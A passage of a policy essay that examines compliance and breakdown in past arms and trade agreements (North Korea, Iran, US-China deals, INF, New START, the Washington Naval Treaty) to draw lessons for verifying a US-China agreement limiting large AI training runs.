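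The journalist Selig Harrison disputed the American case in *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005). He argued that the administration had presented a worst case as fact and had blurred the difference between enrichment for weapons and lower-level enrichment, which the 1994 deal forbade only technically. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) recounts how two American officials conceded that year that the intelligence was sketchy. North Korea had clearly pursued enrichment by November 2010, when it showed a visiting Stanford University team a modern centrifuge plant, but how far it had got by 2002 is still uncertain.

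Each side's response removed something the other valued. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January it restarted the reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that by April 2003 North Korea claimed to have nuclear weapons and to have nearly finished reprocessing 8,000 fuel rods.

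Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks Washington responded to the wrong danger. In the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, he argues that North Korea's uranium enrichment would have taken a decade to become a real threat, while its plutonium would have taken only a few years. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000 and enough material for about 45 in 2020. These estimates are highly uncertain, and some American intelligence officials believed in 2003 that North Korea already had one or two weapons.

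Nobody can know whether North Korea would have kept the plutonium freeze if the oil had continued. The agreement did not specify how Washington could respond to a breach on one route to a bomb while preserving the limits on the other. An AI agreement could face the same problem if, for example, inspectors found a small undeclared cluster while all the declared ones were still complying.

A 2007 deal, which also included South Korea, Japan, China and Russia, matched the two sides' steps more closely. North Korea shut the reactor in July, after the United States had taken longer than expected to release $25 million of frozen funds. It later agreed to twelve measures that would make a restart harder. When the other countries fell behind on their commitments, North Korea slowed the unloading of fuel to 30 rods a day to let them catch up. At that rate, a full core of 8,000 rods takes almost nine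 months to unload. The response was proportionate and kept the deal going for a time.

North Korea also blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008. It left the arrangement in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and by November it said it had reprocessed the fuel. Restarting the reactor after the earlier freeze had taken about a month, but this time satellite images showed no sign of it operating until August 2013. Braun and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest the reactor may have lacked adequate cooling.

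### Iran's limits and the American withdrawal

The Iran nuclear deal avoided some of these problems by making most of Iran's early steps quick and easy to verify. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its uranium enrichment and close its most direct route to plutonium in return for relief from sanctions.

Iran had to act first. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. According to Roll Call's *Overlooked in Nuclear Deal, Iran Gives Up Plutonium* (2015), Iran may have been only months from opening its plutonium plant when it agreed to redesign it. The IAEA confirmed Iran's steps on 16 January 2016, and the United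 States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions the same day.

| | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | Shipped out uranium, removed centrifuges and disabled the Arak core by January 2016 | Lifted nuclear sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's steps |
| Could not undo | The destruction of the reactor core; what inspectors had learned | The income Iran received while sanctions were lifted |
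| Inspectors found | Iran within the main limits until July 2019, apart from two small excesses of heavy water | Nobody inspected American performance |
| Broke or left | Exceeded the limits openly, in stages, from July 2019 | Left in May 2018 |
| Lost or kept | Lost most of the sanctions relief; kept its centrifuges and expertise | Lost the limits on Iran; kept its power to impose sanctions |

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main restrictions would expire, that it did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. None of these objections rested on an IAEA finding that Iran had broken the deal's limits. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out twelve demands for a new agreement, including an end to all enrichment and an Iranian withdrawal from Syria.

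This looks much like a hold-up. Iran had already given up its stockpile and a reactor core, and the United States then demanded more, partly on other subjects. Iran refused the terms and rebuilt its programme, even though its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to well under a million by mid-2019. The withdrawal may still have been worthwhile for officials whose main aim was to weaken Iran economically.

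The American side of the bargain was much easier to reverse. The United States restored all the sanctions within 180 days. It also deterred many European companies from trading with Iran by threatening their access to the American market, so the remaining members could not provide the relief themselves. Iran stayed within the main limits for nearly 14 months after the American withdrawal while waiting for the Europeans to find a way around the sanctions.

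### How fast Iran undid its steps

Iran announced on 8 May 2019 that it would start to reduce its compliance.

| Limit or step under the deal | What Iran did later | Time after May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Exceeded it by 1 July 2019 | Under 2 months |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | Exceeded it in July 2019; reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% in April 2021 | 2, 20 and 23 months |
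| Limits on advanced centrifuges | Began installing more in September 2019 | 4 months |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | Resumed it in November 2019 | 6 months |
| Removal of the Arak reactor core | Had not started the reactor when Israel bombed it in June 2025 | Not reversed in 6 years |

The dates show when Iran chose to act. It moved in stages to put pressure on the other members, so it could probably have reversed most of these steps sooner. It resumed enrichment at Fordow within days of announcing that it would. The centrifuges it had removed were stored under IAEA seal, so they were available again once it decided to break the limits.

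Reversing these steps left Iran closer to a bomb than it had been before the deal. American officials had estimated that producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb would take Iran two or three months before the deal and about a year under it. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the time at about 12 days. By then Iran was using more efficient centrifuges, and new limits could not remove what it had learned from operating them.

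When Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks.

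### The snapback in 2020 and 2025

The Iran deal is also the main test of a snapback clause. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions under the deal, which it had left two years earlier. Thirteen of the 15 Security Council members objected, mostly because they thought the United States had given up the right to do so by leaving, and the Council took no action. If a party withdraws from an AI agreement, its former partners may likewise refuse to help it punish the other side.

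Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and they triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay but won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The clause therefore prevented a veto, as its drafters intended.

A snapback clause can restore a legal duty to impose penalties without ensuring that every country carries it out. Russia, China and Iran declared the snapback invalid, and they maintain that the UN resolution behind the 2015 deal expired on 18 October 2025. The European governments hold that the snapback ended the deal. The threat of snapback was also weaker by 2025 because American sanctions had already done much of the damage.

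The dates suggest that pairing equally burdensome steps can still leave one side exposed if its partner can reverse faster. A presidential order can restore a sanction or an export control within months. A country cannot rebuild a destroyed reactor core that quickly, and it can never make a disclosed training method secret again. If China disclosed how its laboratories work in return for access to American chips, the chips should arrive before the disclosure, or the United States should post a deposit large enough to offset China's greater exposure.

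### American and Chinese promises to each other

The United States and China have never had a deal like these, in which one side gave up a major military capability under inspection. They have made smaller promises to each other, and two of those promises provide some evidence of compliance.

In September 2015, presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement allowed ordinary espionage. In January 2020, the United States and China signed the Phase One trade agreement, in which China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels.

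| | 2015 cyber agreement | 2020 Phase One agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | China appeared to reduce commercial hacking; the United States held back the sanctions it had threatened | The United States halved some tariffs in February 2020; China's purchases were due by the end of 2021 |
| Could not undo | The theft of secrets already taken | Tariff revenue given up |
| Inspectors found | No inspectors; security companies recorded fewer intrusions | No inspectors; trade data showed that China bought 57% of the agreed total |
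| Broke or left | By 2018 American officials said China was in breach, which it denied; neither side formally left | China missed the targets; neither side formally left |
| Lost or kept | Both kept their hacking capabilities | The United States lost expected sales but kept most of its tariffs |

The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that it was seeing fewer than ten network intrusions a month by groups based in China, compared with more than 60 in early 2013. The drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption at the time, and the United States had publicly charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. The agreement may have reinforced a change already under way. Some groups may also have become harder to detect.

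By November 2018 an official of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, which China denied. The trade war had begun that year, so neither government had much goodwill left to protect.

The cyber agreement banned a purpose, which made compliance very difficult to judge. Investigators might trace an intrusion to a Chinese state group, but they would also have to show that the government meant to give the stolen material to Chinese companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a later campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI model to attack about 30 organisations and got into about four. The targets included technology companies, chemical companies and government bodies. Nobody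 can tell from those facts alone whether the campaign broke the 2015 promise or was the kind of espionage it allowed. A ban on AI training "for military advantage" would have the same defect, while a compute threshold would avoid it.

### The missing purchases

The Phase One purchases are easier to measure. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China had to buy $502 billion of the covered goods and services in 2020 and 2021 and actually bought about $289 billion. The target was $200 billion above a baseline of about $302 billion, so China bought none of the additional amount and fell about $13 billion short of the baseline. It bought 83% of the agreed farm goods but only 37% of the agreed energy.

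The causes are disputed. Chinese officials blamed the pandemic, a global recession and disrupted supply chains. The pandemic clearly reduced tourism and study abroad, which count as American service exports. Boeing could deliver few aircraft because regulators had grounded its 737 MAX. Many economists had considered the targets unrealistic from the start. Most of the tariffs on both sides also stayed in place.

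The pandemic is a weak explanation for the shortfall in other goods, however, because China's total goods imports in 2021 were far above their 2017 level. China had the demand but bought from other countries. This does not prove that it never intended to comply. Many of the buyers were private companies with no commercial reason to choose American products, and Beijing could have tried and failed to direct them, or decided not to try.

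China did better on promises its government could keep by changing a rule. The Trump administration reported in October 2020 that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving American meat plants. The administration was seeking re-election and wanted the deal to look successful, but the contrast is plausible. An AI agreement should therefore ask each government for actions it directly controls, such as licensing large clusters, rather than for outcomes that depend on many companies.

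Washington lost relatively little by performing first. It had halved its 15% tariffs on about $120 billion of Chinese goods but kept 25% tariffs on about $250 billion. It could also have raised the reduced tariffs again, although the agreement let China withdraw if China thought this was done in bad faith. The remaining tariffs gave the United States security against a breach but did not produce the purchases. The agreement did not promise to remove those tariffs if China complied, so they gave China little reason to do so.

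### Two different fears

Dodge and Hochberg believe that China would sign an AI agreement to cheat on it. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies broke them. They say China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements and used its national power to prevent their enforcement. They also expect China to gain from any slowdown because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

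The article is right that an American company that secretly broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks to the press and a congressional investigation, while a Chinese company acting for its government would have less to fear. But it asserts China's intentions without measuring its compliance. Its only example from trade is one telecommunications company, and it otherwise relies on comparisons with Weimar and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The Phase One shortfall is better evidence for part of its case, but that shortfall showed up in public figures and China did not hide it.

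Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubt. On 12 May 2025 the US and China announced a tariff truce in Geneva. The next day the US Commerce Department warned that using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. China protested that this undermined the truce, while the US complained that China was slow to resume exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

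The pattern recurred that autumn. On 29 September, between rounds of trade talks, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each side suspended its new measures for a year. Chinese officials probably saw the same pattern in the timing of the November 2026 chip rule.

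American export controls may also have reduced what Washington can offer. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), argues that the controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China must not rely on others for critical technology. The essay offers little direct evidence, but the effect is plausible and would make access to American chips even weaker collateral. Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States unilaterally deny China advanced technology as broadly as possible. A Chinese negotiator could cite that advice as a reason to expect no lasting reward for compliance.

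American critics mainly fear secret cheating by China, while China has more reason to fear that the United States will openly change its policy or leave. American respect for law does not remove that danger, because leaving can be legal. Trump left the Iran deal in public and needed nobody's consent, since the Senate had never ratified it as a treaty. Inspections and chip inventories can expose hidden clusters, but they cannot stop a new president from cancelling an agreement. China would need deposits, a notice period or a commitment from Congress to guard against that.

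### Exploitation after performance

Iran is the clearest example of a country that performed first and then lost what it had been promised. North Korea's case is mixed, because the United States delivered late and North Korea cheated on enrichment while receiving oil. In Phase One, the side that acted first gave up so little that the other side's failure to perform did not hurt it much.

The nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran broke down even though inspectors were reporting, in 2002 and 2018 respectively, that the main limits they monitored were in force. The United States objected to things outside those limits: North Korea's enrichment, and the Iran deal's expiry dates and Iran's missiles and regional policy. An AI agreement limited to large training runs could fail in the same way over a cyberattack, a new kind of model or Taiwan. Widening the agreement to cover such disputes would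 make it much harder to negotiate, so it may be better for the parties to agree in advance that these disputes do not justify suspending inspections.

Keeping the capacity to resume helped the party that had complied, as the earlier example from Fearon's model suggests. Iran's stored centrifuges and North Korea's maintained reactor let each country respond when the benefits stopped, but also made both more dangerous once the deals collapsed. This danger would develop much faster between AI rivals. Iran took almost two years to go from its first breach to 60% enrichment, whereas a laboratory with idle chips and a complete research team could start a forbidden run within weeks.

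Power was very unequal in both nuclear cases. The United States could cut Iran off from much of the world economy with little damage to itself, and Iran had no comparable response. China could respond by restricting rare earths. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply, by the China Focus essay's figure, and the United States suspended its ownership rule within weeks of China's October 2025 controls. Iran's experience therefore probably overstates how easily the United States could exploit a compliant China, although retaliation of this kind also damages the country that uses it.

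Four agreements are also too few to show how often exploitation happens, and they are not a fair sample, because they are well known largely for having failed or disappointed someone. The Russian uranium purchase, in which one side also performed first, attracts far less attention. To estimate the risk, a researcher would have to collect every agreement in which one side performed first, including the uneventful ones, and compare how they ended. Even that sample would contain few pairs of equal rivals and probably none competing over a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

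## Checking the design against treaties with mutual inspection

The United States has signed three treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia under which both sides limited their nuclear missiles and inspected each other. Two of them led to serious disputes over compliance: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which lasted from 1988 to 2019, and New START, which covered long-range weapons and lasted from 2011 to February 2026. The United States accused Russia of violating both, but lost much less than Iran did when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships without inspections, and some opponents of an AI agreement cite it as a warning.

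### Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Both countries had none of these missiles left, so negotiators never had to decide how many Soviet missiles should count as equal to one American missile.

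Inspectors spent the first 90 days checking 31 declared sites in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union against the data each side had supplied. They then watched the destruction and confirmed that sites had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Counting every type of visit, the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540.

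Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's former missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. This monitoring continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union, according to an account carried by the Federation of American Scientists. The main change was new points of entry for inspection teams in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. Stopping them made some sense because the missiles no longer existed, but it would make much less sense under an AI agreement that leaves the chips in use.

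### Eleven years from suspicion to withdrawal

A few years after the inspectors left, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, according to American intelligence. Russia has always denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the following dates.

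| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably starts developing the missile |
| 2008 | The United States notices activity that raises concerns |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States formally finds a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia evidently deploys the missile |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
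| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends, after six months' notice |

Detection took less time than the response. The United States became suspicious within a few years, then took five more years to raise its suspicions with Russia and another six to leave the treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, though he considers the timing ambiguous.

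Longer inspections might not have exposed the missile sooner. Inspectors visited only declared sites, and the permanent factory monitoring covered plants that had made ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles.

Russia also disguised the tests, by the American account. It first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. An AI laboratory could do something similar by perfecting its training code in small permitted runs while assembling a large cluster that it declares is for serving customers. Inspectors would need to consider what a laboratory's permitted activities make possible in combination.

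In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729, a missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty. The United States refused, because looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly, and insisted that Russia destroy it. Inspectors who visited an idle cluster would have the same difficulty, since the chips look the same whatever they did last month. The inspectors would need records made while the chips were running.

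By the time the treaty ended, the United States had gone without land-based missiles of this range for 28 years, including five after it formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. Even so, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The treaty did not restrict missiles on ships and aircraft, so the United States could still reach the same targets. It tested a land-based cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, but did not send a launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024.

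Trump's second stated reason for leaving was that China was building missiles of this range and had never joined the treaty. A two-party AI agreement could likewise fail because of a country outside it, even if both parties complied.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2018, the two countries had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications about the location and movement of weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. That averages 18 inspections a year for each side over seven years, and nearly six notifications a day.

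In one type of inspection, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Suppose a country secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in ten. One random inspection would have a 10% chance of exposing this, and the ten inspections allowed each year would together have a 65% chance, provided the altered missiles were spread evenly among the bases. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that satellites and other national intelligence alone cannot supply all of this information.

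The treaty's original ten-year term gave the first Trump administration a chance to bargain. In late 2020, the administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Biden then agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks after taking office. When an agreement expires by default, the side more willing to let it end has this kind of leverage.

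### Matched withholding

The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending New START but would keep to the numerical limits. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. The United States also kept to the limits, but it withheld roughly what Russia was withholding, as the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains.

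| What Russia stopped doing | American response |
|---|---|
| Accepting inspections, from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas, announced on 1 June 2023 |
| Sending notifications, from 28 February 2023 | Stopped sending its own on 1 June 2023 |
| Supplying data twice a year, from March 2023 | Withheld its own data on 30 March 2023 |
| Meeting to agree on exchanges of missile-test data | Announced on 1 June 2023 that it would supply none |

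The United States warned Russia in advance and offered to reverse every measure if Russia complied again. It also limited its own exposure fairly well. It sent notifications for about three months without receiving any, but it gave Russia no data in the data exchange because it first confirmed that Russia would not provide its own.

The United States kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises, as separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required. These notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack. For the same reason, the US-China channel for AI incidents should be exempt from any retaliation over a verification dispute.

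The United States avoided one-sided disclosure by matching Russia's withholding, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia never readmitted inspectors, and the treaty's joint commission did not meet in 2023 or 2024. The State Department could no longer certify that Russia was within the warhead limit. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach. It did not conclude that the noncompliance threatened American security.

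The United States could wait because it could still observe Russia's forces from outside. Outside observation would reveal less about AI. If China stopped sending chip records and the United States did the same, satellite images might show a new data centre, but not whether an existing one had started a forbidden training run. An AI agreement therefore needs a deadline as well as a rule that lets each side withhold records when the other does. For example, the right to resume unrestricted training could begin after 30 days without records.

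Matched withholding also works only for things the parties exchange continually, such as monthly records, and not for a training method already disclosed or a training run already postponed.

### After New START expired

The treaty allowed only one extension, so it ended on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin proposed that both countries keep to its limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). In January, he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

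Russia's foreign minister said after the expiry that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither country can inspect the other to confirm this. Trump wants a new treaty that covers more Russian weapons and, if possible, includes China. China says the two larger nuclear powers must make cuts first.

By August the United States and Russia had no dialogue on arms control, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) reported that Trump was still seeking a three-way deal before the November summit in Shenzhen and that China was still reluctant.

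The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces without building new missiles, by adding stored warheads to the ones they have. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate in February that Russia could move ahead quickly if the United States started such a race. Stored warheads, like idle AI chips, help both the country that breaches an agreement and the victim of the breach.

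### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. At a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping 66 large warships (30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese), some of them unfinished. The treaty signed in February 1922 changed the list but kept most of the cuts. The American navy sank the battleship *Washington* as a target when it was about three-quarters complete.

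The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. It also stopped most new construction for ten years, and a 1930 treaty extended this pause to the end of 1936. Apart from two British ships that the treaty allowed, the three largest navies did not start another battleship until 1937.

Nobody had the right to board a ship and measure it. Battleships were too large to hide, but their exact weight was easier to misstate. Japan and Italy built several cruisers (smaller warships) that weighed well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

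### The R Street argument against signing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, uses this treaty as a warning in *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a summit between Trump and Xi. The institute supports talks on AI but opposes any binding agreement. It says the naval treaty "merely reorganized the competition" in favour of the country willing to defect. When Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

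Some of this is right. Navies did shift their rivalry from battleships to cruisers. The treaty also banned new fortifications at American bases in the Philippines and Guam, which left them weaker when Japan attacked in 1941. And the United States, Britain and France signed another treaty in 1936 that kept limits on their battleships after Japan refused to join.

That 1936 treaty had a safeguard, however. It limited guns to 14 inches but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan had not accepted the smaller size by April 1937. Japan did not, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. In 1938 the three countries also raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could include a similar clause that loosens the limits for the remaining parties once a rival exceeds them.

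The treaty also probably didn't give Japan a lasting advantage. Many Japanese naval officers opposed it because it limited Japan to 60% of American strength. Without the treaty, the United States could have used its much larger economy to build a wider lead. The American navy was weak in the early 1930s partly because Congress had not paid for all the ships that the treaties permitted. Once both countries were free to build, the United States completed ten new battleships by 1945, while Japan completed two.

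This restraint left the United States with some early disadvantages in the Pacific, but it spared all three countries about 14 years of competitive battleship building. R Street mentions that the treaty appeared to work for a decade but does not count this as a benefit. To support its argument, R Street would have to compare the treaty with what would have happened without it, which in 1921 was probably a continued race.

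R Street's second example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated by secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme. This is better evidence for R Street's concern about undetected cheating, though the United States probably gave up little by joining the treaty, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

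Neither of these treaties provided for routine inspections, so they cannot show that an inspected agreement would fail. R Street argues, in effect, that inspection would not help, because a compliant AI research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules, and AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. This objection is strong against an agreement that limits what models can do, but weaker against Daley's proposal, which measures computing and allows both countries to continue training. Computing is an imperfect measure of an AI system's power, as tonnage was of a warship's.

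### The record of nuclear inspections

Baker's 2023 study is an early attempt to find out whether nuclear verification could work for AI. He examined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements between the United States and Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure. Weaker systems failed when Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran built secret nuclear facilities while inspectors were mainly checking the declared ones.

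This record is encouraging but contains few real tests. Baker notes that neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught such an attempt. The public also cannot know about violations that have stayed secret.

Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems of verifying large AI training runs could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. For this to happen, researchers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments must start with a limited inspection system that they can expand. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union extended inspections from intermediate-range to long-range missiles in START I, signed in 1991.

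His conclusion addresses how hard it is to check compliance, but not what happens if one side is cheated. The risk of joining the nuclear treaties was also easier to accept because the two sides had similar stakes, the treaties limited objects that inspectors could count, and rearming was slow. These conditions hold only partly for AI.

### Equal stakes

Under New START, each country kept enough warheads to destroy the other. If Russia had secretly deployed 100 more, it would have exceeded the limit by about 6%, but the United States could still have retaliated. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, W was close to 1, because winning the race would have given a country little it could use.

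The balance was never perfect, and the treaties weakened when it shifted. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He argues that a country becomes interested in cheating or withdrawing when changes in military power leave it at a disadvantage, and suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. In 2002 the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, although he says Russia was complying.

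AI probably lacks the condition that made betrayal tolerable under New START. The United States believes it is ahead, and neither country has an AI equivalent of a nuclear force that can survive an attack and strike back. Betrayal would still be tolerable if a lead in AI proved temporary and easy to copy. But if a lead grew by speeding up further AI research, a small violation could matter far more than 100 extra warheads. Governments have to decide whether to sign before they know which kind of lead AI gives.

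### Countable objects

Missiles and warheads are physical objects, so inspectors could count them, measure them and watch workers cut them up. Instruments could sometimes distinguish objects that looked the same. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 were identical on the outside, but inspectors told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

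Fujimoto and Benz, of an American government laboratory, say that no comparable test can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. They also point out that AI is digital and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. AI inspectors would therefore need access to commercial property, but nuclear inspectors already visit privately owned power stations in many countries.

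AI chips can be counted, so an inventory can work much as it did for missiles. A compute threshold is harder to verify because it limits what the chips do. It resembles the INF Treaty's range limit, under which the two sides argued for years about how far a missile could fly, though both agreed that it existed. Drafters should expect similar arguments about how many operations a cluster performed and decide in advance which records would settle them.

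The Quincy Institute brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that successful nuclear agreements usually covered a narrow subject, such as one type of weapon, but verified it thoroughly. This gave each side enough confidence to feel less pressure to cheat first. An AI agreement limited to very large training runs would follow this pattern, but it would leave out dangerous work that needs less computing.

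### Slow rearmament

AI differs most from the earlier cases in how quickly a country can rearm. Japan started building its first *Yamato* battleship in November 1937 and finished it in December 1941. Russia took about a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729 missile. The other side could discover such projects late, argue about them for years and still have time to respond.

In the earlier AI example, 20,000 existing chips could complete a forbidden training run in 15 days. The United States took six years to leave the INF Treaty after first raising its concerns with Russia. A government that took that long to leave an AI agreement would be responding to technology that its rival had long since replaced.

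A country that has to make new chips or build a hidden data centre needs months or years, and its rival may notice the orders, construction and power supply. Chips that are already installed and doing permitted work are a greater danger. An agreement can use physical barriers to slow their conversion to prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart describe one such barrier, weak connections between groups of chips. If replacing those connections took six weeks and inspectors checked them weekly, the other side would have about five weeks' warning before a large run could start.
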